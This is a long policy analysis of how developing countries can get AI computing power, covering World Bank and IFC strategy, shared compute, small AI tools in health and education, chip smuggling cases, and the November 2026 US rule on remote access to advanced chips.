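Sharing chips saves money mainly by keeping them busy. Suppose an H100 costs $25,000 and lasts five years. If one ministry uses it 20 percent of the time, each hour of use costs about $2.85, before electricity, staff and the building. If several countries share it and use it 70 percent of the time, the cost falls to about $0.82.

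Monaco, whose territory is too small to protect its records from a natural disaster, put a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021, as Estonia had done earlier. Australia is considering something similar for Pacific island states that cannot attract private data centers. The difficulty is political, because international law on embassies does not cover these sites and each pair of governments has to negotiate its own agreement. Both must also trust the company that runs the building and the company's home government.

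Some governments help people rent computing instead. South Korea gave AI start-ups vouchers for up to $33,000 of computing on local clouds. At the Amazon price quoted earlier, $33,000 would rent one machine with eight H100s for two weeks. Several Chinese cities have promised vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000. The Bank considers vouchers a short-term measure because they are expensive to expand, often go to start-ups and universities that already have some compute, and don't ease the shortage of chips.

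Its advice depends on the country. Large countries that are already fairly advanced in AI can consider national supercomputers and partnerships with technology companies. Small countries with good networks should look at regional facilities. Countries without basic infrastructure should pay for broadband first. Many undersea cables now reach Africa's coasts, but much of their capacity goes unused because too few lines carry data inland. Without those lines, an inland clinic could not use a new data center on the coast.

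### Getting a country ready

Governments can prepare for AI without buying chips, and much of the World Bank's advice is about laws and purchasing rules. The World Bank Group's work includes a study of 15 priority countries and a 2026 tool for assessing cloud and data center regulation.

Data rules are a natural place to start. A government that treats every file as secret must keep even road maps and school timetables in its own buildings. If it sorts data by sensitivity, it can put harmless files on the cheapest cloud and keep tax records under tighter control. The law must also specify when personal data may leave the country, what security a cloud company must provide, and who is liable if a customer stores something illegal. Hospitals and banks are unlikely to move to the cloud while these points are uncertain.

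Old procurement rules can stop a ministry from using the cloud even when the data law allows it. A ministry buys servers once at a known price, but its cloud bill changes every month, and a budget officer may have no legal way to approve that bill.

The Bank is helping Romania move up to 60 government applications to the cloud, and officials have to settle such questions for each one. Before moving the payment system, for example, they need to know where the records will be, how quickly the provider must restore service after a failure, and how to budget for a month of heavy use. Together, the applications also make the government a large and dependable customer, which could persuade a cloud company to invest locally.

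However, Romania belongs to the European Union and has far more engineers and money than most countries that borrow from the Bank. Good rules will not help much in ministries that lack the staff to apply them. Large cloud companies already offer free credits to start-ups, researchers and governments in developing countries, but these often go unused because too few people know how to set up the systems.

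The reforms also affect which companies win business. The Bank wants clear licensing and equal treatment of providers, and it hopes government demand will eventually support domestic cloud companies. But in an open tender, the three American companies that lead the world market would start with a large advantage.

### Adopt, adapt, then advance

*World Development Report 2026* distinguishes between adopting AI that others have made, adapting it to local conditions, and advancing the frontier by building leading models and the infrastructure behind them. It recommends the first two to all developing countries and the third to very few.

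Cost is the main reason. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend about $775 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, which is more than Argentina's economy produced in 2025 ($681 billion). The main loans and investments that development lenders have made in data centers since 2021, listed earlier, total about 0.2 percent of the five companies' expected 2026 spending.

Adoption costs much less and is already common. About a fifth of small firms across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots at work, compared with a quarter in the United States. These averages come from a survey of formal businesses with 5 to 19 workers, so they leave out street trading and family farming, which employ most people in the poorest countries.

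An AI tool that works well in a rich country can fail elsewhere. An AI system in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from patients in high-income countries. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients differed from those in Britain. A system that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20 percent of the photographs that nurses took because the clinics' lighting did not match that in its training images.

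More chips would not have solved any of these problems, but adaptation needs some compute. The method that needs the least gives an existing model access to local documents, such as a country's treatment guidelines, when it answers. Fine-tuning goes further by training the model again on local examples. A few developers have built models from scratch for neglected languages, including InkubaLM, a South African model for five African languages. Even a model built this way may need far less compute than a frontier model.

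The two World Bank reports differ somewhat on how scarce compute is. The 2025 report calls it a key bottleneck for using AI as well as for training it. In the surveys behind the 2026 report, firms that have not adopted AI mostly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs, while governments cite skills, internet connections and poor data. Computing may be part of those high costs, but few respondents seem to see the lack of a data center as the main obstacle. The reports probably differ because they focus on different users. A shortage of compute quickly limits a researcher training a Swahili speech model, but not a shopkeeper who has never tried a chatbot.

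### The evidence for small AI

The Bank's preferred kind of adaptation is "small AI". The term covers both compact models that can run on a phone and narrow tools that use a large model in a distant data center and reach people by text message or voice call. Stan's *World Bank backs 'small AI' for developing countries* (2026) reports that the Bank's Paschal Donohoe expects compact models in local languages to speed up growth. The Bank's blog post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends small AI over building frontier models.

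The best results come from education and health. In Ghana, students used Rori, a mathematics tutor that worked by text message on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, roughly 35 hours in all. They gained nearly a full year of learning at a cost of about $5 each. In Kenya, a randomized trial across 40 health facilities tested PROMPTS, a chatbot for mothers. Those with access to it learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. The trial is strong evidence that the chatbot changed behavior, but not that fewer mothers or babies fell ill.

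Other results are harder to interpret. Cough Against TB, an Indian tool that screens for tuberculosis by analyzing the sound of a cough, correctly flagged nine in ten people with the disease, but the *World Development Report* gives no rate of false alarms. If 5 in 1,000 people had tuberculosis and the tool wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest, the clinic would test about 100 healthy people to find four or five sick ones. Nuru, which works offline on a phone, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did, but a farmer still needs treatment for the plant.

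Some tools mainly help people who are already doing well. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small businesses on stock, customers and marketing, but only the stronger businesses benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. Research on AI's effects is especially thin in health care, where only 0.2 percent of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

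These tools can run on surprisingly little hardware. Suppose a million students used a tutor like Rori for two sessions a week, and that in each session the model wrote 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That makes 12 billion tokens a week. If all the sessions took place during 25 school hours:

12,000,000,000 ÷ 90,000 seconds = about 133,000 tokens per second

An H100 running a small model for many users at once might produce 2,500 tokens a second. At that rate, the country would need about 53 chips, or seven standard servers, which draw about 71 kilowatts, roughly 0.1 percent of the 60 megawatts that BytePlus has taken in Malaysia. Because demand would peak at certain hours and the model must also process what students write, a real system might need several times as much hardware, which would still fit in one room.

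The estimate depends heavily on the kind of AI. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can produce hundreds of times more text than an AI tutor does in a reply, and they usually rely on much larger models. If most of the economic gain from AI comes from agents, a country that planned only for small AI will have to rent or build much more computing capacity.

### The October 2026 strategy

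The World Bank Group launched its first digital strategy in Seoul on October 20, 2026. The strategy has four priorities: reliable connections, cheaper phones and data, digital services and skills, and readiness for AI. The AI part covers connectivity, compute, local data and skills, so it closely follows the four Cs.

The World Bank proposes an AI Infrastructure and Readiness Initiative, which would give countries shared access to AI chips and charge them for what they use. IANS's *World Bank unveils first digital strategy* (2026) reports that the Bank presents this as an alternative to expensive national data centers. Both that article and Paul's *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access* (2026) report that the initiative will begin in Africa and Latin America.

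The plan suits demand in small countries. A weather service needs many chips for a few hours each day, while a university may need them for a month before a conference and hardly at all afterward. Neither could justify buying enough for its busiest period. But someone must pay for the chips before the first customer arrives, and the savings disappear if customers do not come, because a shared cluster that is busy 20 percent of the time costs as much per hour of work as a national one that is equally underused.

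Paying by the hour also does not make the service cheap. A university with no research budget cannot afford $2 an hour, let alone $12, so the poorest users may also need vouchers or grants. Location matters less, because a cluster in Nairobi or São Paulo could serve most users in its region if their governments allow data to cross borders.

The Bank measures its broader digital work by the number of people it reaches. It wants 600 million people to use broadband and another 400 million to use digital services by 2030, according to the World Bank's *Digital and AI* (2026). That target gives its staff more reason to connect a district in Mozambique than to add data center capacity in Johor.

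### Does IFC's lending fit the advice?

The *World Development Report* advises most countries to start small, while IFC, also part of the World Bank Group, continues to lend for some of the largest data centers in the industry. AirTrunk's two sites in Malaysia will have 420 megawatts of capacity, thousands of times what the hypothetical tutor for a million students would need. The report does not bind IFC or necessarily reflect the views of the Bank's board.

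One defense is that private regional hubs are separate from national AI needs. The report advises governments on how to use AI, while IFC finances companies that rent space to paying tenants, wherever the tenants' own customers are. To earn money from foreign companies, Malaysia can host more data centers than it needs itself, just as it has for decades assembled more computer chips than it uses.

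This defense works if the hub really is private. YCO's site in the Philippines may not be, since the tenant might not repay the full cost of the power line and water plants that others will build for it. The 2025 report warns that tax exemptions for data centers can reduce revenue and affect electricity prices, at the expense of businesses that employ more people.

The benefits to the host country also have to be large enough. The Bank's main example is Northern Virginia, which has about 200 data centers, more than anywhere else. In 2018 the industry directly supported nearly 15,000 jobs in Virginia and, counting suppliers and workers' spending, more than 45,000. It brought in $600 million in state and local taxes. These figures come from a local technology business association, and they describe an unusually large cluster with many suppliers nearby. Johor may get some of the same benefits,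 but it imports the most expensive equipment, and a data center needs few workers once built.

Separating hubs from national needs also weakens a common argument for the loans, that they help close the gap in compute between rich and poor countries. The Bank measures this gap partly by each country's colocation capacity in megawatts. By that measure, the site BytePlus has leased will make Malaysia better supplied even if every chip there serves customers in Europe. Raxio's data centers in Africa are much smaller, but they are likely to do more for local users because they rent space to various businesses.

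IFC's large loans can therefore be consistent with the Bank's advice if IFC judges them as it would a factory or a port, by jobs, taxes, exports and demand for power and water. If the loans are supposed to give Malaysians or Filipinos more access to AI, they need a separate justification. For example, IFC could ask a tenant to reserve some capacity for local universities at a low price.

The Bank's loans to governments are harder to defend in this way because they are meant to meet national needs. *Mauritania and World Bank Expand WARDIP Programme to Include AI Infrastructure* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Mauritania and the Bank agreed in June 2026 to extend a West African digital program to AI infrastructure and skills. A few servers for universities and ministries would follow the Bank's advice, but a large national data center would not, because Mauritania has only about five million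 people.

### Debt and unused capacity

Even modest projects can be risky for governments that already owe a lot. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argues that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full cost of such policies badly. He would rather they improve governance and help businesses use AI.

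The costs are easy to miss because many do not appear as spending. Suppose a government persuades a company to build a data center by promising to buy $10 million of services a year for ten years. The first year's budget shows only $10 million, although the government has committed to $100 million. If ministries use only 40 percent of the services, the government pays $6 million a year for services nobody uses. Cheap electricity for the site may appear only as a loss at the state power company, and a tax exemption may not appear anywhere.

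Grigorian's objection applies most strongly to national data centers and long purchase commitments. The Bank itself promotes such commitments. The objection applies much less to IFC's loan to AirTrunk, where private owners take the first losses. Shared computing could reduce the risk if participating governments do not have to guarantee a minimum payment.

Another criticism is that development banks finance components but neglect their use. A health ministry might get one loan for fiber, another for a data center and a third for digital identity cards. Even if all three projects finished on time, a nurse might still have no AI tool that works in her clinic, because nobody had paid to adapt one, train her to use it or repair it. In *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs*, Militzer (2026) calls on multilateral development banks to rethink how they finance AI deployments in these countries.

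Loans suit construction because it has a clear end, but an AI tool needs money every year for computing, staff, new data and accuracy checks. The *World Development Report* supports part of this criticism by recommending that governments fund AI as a continuing operation. The Bank also measures its 2030 target in users instead of cables. But a person can use a digital payment system every day without using AI, so the target will not show whether AI loans work.

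### Would countries without compute stay dependent?

The opposing view is that renting compute is cheap only until the owner raises the price or cuts off the service. On this view, small AI keeps a country without its own compute dependent on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. The Bank takes this danger seriously, saying that the concentration of chips, data centers and models in a few countries may leave others dependent on technology they do not control.

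The *World Development Report*'s chapter on political power treats AI as a technology with geopolitical stakes and notes that developing countries rely on a few major economies to buy their exports. Offending either the United States or China is therefore risky, and a government that chooses one side's chips may worry about losing access to the other's market. The report also notes that the members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply group, have close defense, economic and trade ties with the United States. Many of the poorest countries have little to offer in any of these areas.

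Adaptation is vulnerable because it usually starts from an open model made elsewhere. The share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. A model that a developer in Nairobi has already downloaded is hard to take back, but it will gradually fall behind newer ones. Owning a data center would not give the developer access to a newer closed model.

Domestic compute also leaves the main choke point, chip supply, in place. A national data center in Kenya would still need chips from Nvidia or one of very few competitors, and the United States could still require licenses for them. But foreign decisions would take effect more slowly. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, while chips already in Nairobi will usually keep working for years, even if the government cannot buy more or get spare parts.

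That is a good reason to keep the computers for payments, hospitals and tax records in the country, or at least to keep a backup under the government's control. Most of this work needs ordinary servers, and the related AI tools may need only a few dozen advanced chips. The same concern is a much weaker reason to build a 100-megawatt AI data center, especially if a foreign tenant will own the chips.

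AI sovereignty could even become a development trap. A government that borrows heavily for a national AI data center may have less to spend on schools, electricity and internet connections, which people need before they can use it. As of 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity, and 89 percent of the region's ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. The chips would be out of date within a few years, and the government would have to borrow again to replace them.

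## Diversion and the November 2026 chip rule

The owner of an AI chip in Malaysia can use it to serve a local hospital, but could also resell it to a buyer in China or rent it to a Chinese company over the internet. Reselling it to China without a license is diversion, a crime under US law. Renting it to a Chinese company generally needed no license until November 19, 2026, when the new BIS rule took effect. BIS issued the rule in response to evidence of both smuggling and renting, and the evidence of renting is clearer.

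### Smuggled chips

Nobody keeps count of smuggled chips, so every estimate is rough. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It based these figures on press reports of individual cases and other indirect evidence. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would have cost about $3.5 billion and would need about 179 megawatts, three times the capacity that ByteDance's subsidiary BytePlus has taken at the Malaysian site. At the low estimate, the chips would need only about 13 megawatts. Such a wide range makes it hard to tell whether smuggling is a minor source of China's advanced chips or one of the main ones.

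Prosecutions give a firmer minimum. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner, who had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips. A single company may therefore have handled more than half as many chips as the think tank's low estimate for all of 2024, though some never left the United States and some were shipped in 2025.

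Other cases are allegations made in criminal charges. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida accused four people of sending 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in 2025. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers worth $390 million, which had gone from Singapore to Malaysia.

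These cases make it very likely that smuggling through Southeast Asia is a real business. They can't show how large it is, because they include only what investigators found. They also can't show that the region has much more smuggling than others, since investigators may have looked there first.

### Megaspeed

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company was helping Chinese companies evade the export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating it. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion.

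The reported sums have since grown to $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, according to reports cited by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, which says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Democrats in the House of Representatives want records that would show whether US officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

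The investigations and the large purchases are well documented, but the claim that Megaspeed's chips reached China is still an allegation. The kind of help investigators suspect also matters, because shipping chips to China without a license would have been illegal, while keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese customers may have been legal at the time.

Electricity use could help settle the question. $12 billion would buy up to 300,000 Blackwell chips at $40,000 each, and running them would take about 600 megawatts. A company that had bought that many chips but was using far less power would have to explain where the other chips were.

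BIS does not name Megaspeed in the new rule, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out, but the case had put the Commerce Department under pressure. Shortly before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

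### Rented chips

Chinese companies began renting chips soon after the first controls. The speech recognition company iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100s but could rent them through third parties, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. ByteDance's arrangement to use 36,000 Blackwell chips through a Malaysian cloud operator, described earlier, works the same way on a much larger scale.

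The Wall Street Journal described two other cases in 2025. Engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing data to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers. In Indonesia, the Shanghai company INF Tech arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the phone company Indosat had bought for a data center in Jakarta. Neither arrangement appears to have broken the chip rules in force at the time.

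There is a reasonable case for allowing such rentals. The chips stay outside China, the operator can cut off the customer, and the rent helps pay for data centers that may also serve local users. The rentals also earn money for American chip designers and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But training a model takes only weeks or months, and the customer can then copy the model to China. After that, the operator can't get the model back by cutting off access to the chips. For those who believe advanced models will help China's military, rented chips are therefore nearly as dangerous as smuggled ones.

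However, the statute BIS relies on for export controls deals with goods, software and technology, and does not clearly cover renting out computing power, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS. RASA is a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the House passed a version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. Industry groups and foreign governments dislike the idea of the United States having such broad power over an international service. IAPS, by contrast, says the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

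BIS issued the November 2026 rule without waiting for the bill. The rule requires a license to supply chips to a data center that will rent them out. BIS is thus using its existing power over goods to control a service.

### The March 2026 draft

Earlier in the year the Commerce Department had considered something much broader, a license requirement for AI chips going almost anywhere in the world. Press reports in early March 2026 described a draft with different treatment for different quantities of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation:

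| Order | Approximate power needed | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Up to 2 megawatts | Simple review, with some exemptions |
| 1,000 to 200,000 chips | 2 to 400 megawatts | Approval in advance, with conditions such as site visits |
| More than 200,000 chips for one company in one country | More than 400 megawatts | Security promises from the host government and investment in American AI |

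Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft covered the whole world, but it had no fixed national caps. A university in Kenya or Malawi would have faced a simple review at most. If its tenants had filled it with GB300s, YCO's 300-megawatt project in the Philippines would have needed advance approval and perhaps a visit from American inspectors.

The department withdrew the draft on March 13. The November rule is narrower because it adds a general license requirement for only five countries. Almost all of sub-Saharan Africa is better off under it than it would have been under the draft, but Indonesia and Malaysia may not be.

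### Licenses for five countries

Sellers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. All but Singapore are middle-income countries. The Commerce secretary can add other countries, such as Kenya or India, without a new law, but must first consult the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

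The license requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must then report such shipments monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The nationality of the building's owner does not matter, so Microsoft could install its own chips in a Malaysian company's data center without its supplier needing a license under this part of the rule.

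BIS says it chose the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times notes that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence of that risk. The public record supports some of the choices better than others. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all appear in smuggling cases. The best-known Indonesian case, Indosat's, involved renting rather than smuggling, and the second part of the rule would cover renting anyway. None of the cases described above involves Brazil.

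BIS may have been thinking of future risks. Chinese companies announced $41 billion for Brazil in 2025, which would make the country an obvious place for them to seek computing power. That risk is not evidence that chips have gone missing, though officials could have information they have not published. American partnerships evidently gave little protection. Singapore, one of the first members of the US-led supply group Pax Silica, is on the list, while India, which joined later, is not.

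A license requirement can reduce smuggling because officials see the buyer's name before the chips leave. They can refuse an unknown company that wants thousands of chips and has no data center. But legitimate buyers have to wait for the same check, and a smuggler who lies convincingly may still pass it. Bureaucracy Times asks how much smuggling new license requirements could prevent that better enforcement of the old rules could not. The chips in the Texas case already required a license, so the main failure there was in enforcement.

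Smugglers could also move to countries where most buyers need no license, such as the Philippines or India. BIS could respond by adding those countries too, which would make the rule more like the worldwide system that the Commerce Department dropped in March.

### Data centers with Chinese customers

The other main part of the rule applies everywhere outside the United States, including Kenya, India and Germany. A supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from Macau or the D:5 countries, which include China. As in the 2023 controls, those companies' foreign subsidiaries count too.

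In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask, so a server company can't protect itself by never asking a data center who its customers are. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

Morrison Foerster explains several features that make the requirement harder to avoid:

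- **Linked sites count together.** If several data centers share their resources and balance work among them as one system, BIS adds up the computing they provide. A company with three linked sites cannot give a Chinese customer 12 million TPP at each.
- **A later change of use counts.** Suppose a data center in Nairobi buys 2,000 H100s for Kenyan banks, loses some of them as customers and rents 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company two years later. That change needs a license even though the original sale did not, and even if the chips have a new owner who took no part in that sale.
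- **Foreign assembly makes no difference.** US export rules normally ignore small amounts of American content in a foreign product. That allowance does not apply here, so a supplier cannot escape the requirement by putting American chips into a foreign-made server.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial when a Chinese-owned company buys advanced chips for its own data center outside China. BytePlus could therefore have a better chance of approval if another company owned the chips at its Malaysian site and rented them to BytePlus. The owner would still need a license to bring the chips into Malaysia, unless it was American.

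There is also an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. The exception could be very valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. A data center could provide any amount of computing for TikTok's recommendations without triggering this requirement, but the threshold would apply if ByteDance used the chips to train a chatbot. The same chips can do both, so the operator would have to know what its customer was running.

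The rule seems to leave one large gap, for Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a sale to a data center in Virginia is none of these. Part of the reason for the gap may be that American authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor.

### Services that already existed

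Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. They must have the license by then, not just a pending application. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying more American chips.

BIS had been more reassuring in June. It confirmed the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies but told legitimate data center operators they did not have to stop using the chips they had, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

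Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new statements about older data centers significant but contestable. If a Malaysian operator bought chips legally in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since, nobody has exported or transferred anything in November 2026, so whether BIS can require a license to continue the rental is debatable. That may be why BIS threatens the operator's future chip supplies instead of relying only on penalties for the existing service. For an operator that needs new chips every few years, that threat could be as effective as a penalty.

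The rule is already in force, although the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. BIS is unlikely to change the threshold before the 90 days run out, because that happens less than a month after comments close. Goods that were already in transit have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

The rule's origin was unusual too. BIS says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS's licensing officers will have to settle many practical questions about a text that other agencies wrote.

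### How much is 12 million TPP?

In H100s, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 = about 758 H100s

758 ÷ 8 chips per server × 10.2 kilowatts = about 970 kilowatts

That is just under one megawatt, or 1.9 percent of a 50-megawatt data center. If the data center were full of H100s, it would have about 621 million TPP, or 52 times the threshold.

With newer chips the limit is even lower in megawatts. A GB300 can perform about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it 60,000 TPP. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip:

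12,000,000 TPP ÷ 60,000 TPP per GB300 = 200 GB300s

200 × 2 kilowatts = 400 kilowatts

This is 0.8 percent of the 50-megawatt site. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a data center would reach the limit with fewer than three racks. As with the Diffusion Rule's national caps, the number of chips allowed will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

The threshold would have caught all the larger rentals described above, if the customers were not using the chips for recommendations. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta total about 83 million TPP, or seven times the threshold. ByteDance's 36,000 total about 1.3 billion TPP, more than 100 times the threshold.

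Even so, 758 H100s are not a trivial amount of computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 2.79 million hours of work on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. Ignoring the difference in links:

2,790,000 hours ÷ 758 chips = about 3,680 hours, or five months

A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing to train a similar model without anyone needing a license under this part of the rule. It could not come close to training a leading model of late 2026. If 758 H100s each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, they would take about ten years to reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

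10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (758 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = about 330 million seconds

The limit restricts inference less than training, because a company can spread inference over many sites. Fifty unlinked data centers could each provide slightly less than the threshold, for a total of almost 38,000 H100s. This would be awkward and expensive for the company, and hard for BIS to notice. But the company would struggle to train an advanced model across those sites, and that is the use BIS emphasizes most.

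### Which borrowers need licenses

The November 2026 rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, so a company shipping H100s to a Kenyan bank no longer has to rely on a promise that the Diffusion Rule won't be enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also restored the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

The table shows the position in December 2026 for some of the main countries where the World Bank Group lends, using BIS's country lists.

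| Buyers that need a license | Countries |
|---|---|
| Mainly Chinese-owned companies, and data centers with large D:5 or Macau customers | Argentina, Bangladesh, Colombia, Ethiopia, India, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Mexico, Mozambique, Nigeria, Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Türkiye |
| Most buyers, except qualifying American companies | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand |
| Most buyers, including American companies (D:1 or D:4) | Egypt, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Uzbekistan, Viet Nam |
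| Most buyers, usually with a presumption of denial (D:5) | Afghanistan, Central African Republic, China, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Somalia, South Sudan |

Most of the Bank's large borrowers are in the first row. For an ordinary buyer in India or Nigeria, the destination itself creates no obstacle. Brazil and Indonesia are the largest borrowers for which the rules became stricter in November.

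The exclusion for American companies covers only the five newly added countries, so Microsoft can bring advanced chips into Thailand without a license but needs one for Viet Nam.

D:5 has more than 20 members, according to Johnson, and their AI capacity varies widely. China can design its own AI chips and has thousands of AI companies, while South Sudan has hardly any data centers. China is also eligible for case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, an advantage the poorer members don't have. The law firm Pillsbury describes that review as part of an arrangement in which the US government receives a 25 percent fee.

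The limit on remote access restricts these poorer countries less. A Congolese university can rent up to 12 million TPP from a data center in Nairobi without anyone having to apply for a license, far more than it is likely to need. The small AI tutor for a million students, estimated earlier, would use about 53 H100s. However, the threshold applies to the data center, so a cautious operator would add up what all its customers from D:5 countries rent. If a Chinese company were already using almost the whole allowance in Nairobi, the Congolese university could push the total over the limit, and the operator might turn the university away.

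### How governments responded

Malaysia has the most to lose from the rule and has commented on it the most. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers should comply with the rule. The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially told it the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

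Malaysia also asked the United States to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply when a data center provides services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The question is sensible because Malaysia has many colocation companies, and one that provides only space and power may not know what computers its tenant has installed or whether the tenant is renting them to someone else.

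Malaysia's government promised to conduct its own search for illegal exports. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and other enforcement agencies would help review shipments. The government already has a law to enforce, because Malaysia has required a permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips since July 2025.

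By December 1, Johari had complained to parliament that Malaysia lacked the information to do this because it had no proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is fair. License applications will name new buyers, and the monthly reports should show BIS what American companies receive. Neither will show who has the chips that arrived in earlier years, though Nvidia and the server makers should have records of their first sales. Licensing information is normally confidential under US law, so BIS would have to decide that sharing it was in the national interest.

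Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line the same day. He accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Taken literally, his position accepts the part of the rule that affects Malaysia least, because American companies can avoid the new destination license by reporting. The rule mostly burdens Malaysian, Chinese and other foreign buyers, and BIS decides whether to license their chips even if Malaysia welcomes their investment.

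Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil do not appear to have taken detailed public positions by early December.

BIS has given all five governments a reason to cooperate. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it may respond with import restrictions, further chip controls or a lower status in the US export system. It may also put individual companies on the Entity List, which cuts them off from many American goods. The rule does not make clear how BIS would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that lacks the staff or records to stop it. Malaysia seems to have asked for names partly to settle that question in advance.

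### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS has few people to check on chips abroad. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security reported that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. One officer can visit a data center and count servers, but cannot regularly check more than a hundred projects in Malaysia as well as those in Indonesia and Thailand. The new license applications will also take up officials' time in Washington.

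Diversion through rental is harder to detect than smuggling. An inspector can see that 1,000 chips are missing from a building, but must investigate to learn who is using chips that are still there. The customer on the contract may be a reseller in Singapore renting them to a Chinese company. The data center can require the reseller to identify its customers, but it has a financial reason not to press too hard.

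A cloud company must know how many chips it has assigned to each customer to bill them, and the threshold is simple to calculate from that number. BIS could ask for these records when it reviews a license. The exception for recommender systems needs more intrusive evidence, because the number of chips is not enough to determine whether a customer is ranking videos or training a language model. Operators that monitored customers' programs closely enough to be sure could lose business from companies that want to keep their work private.

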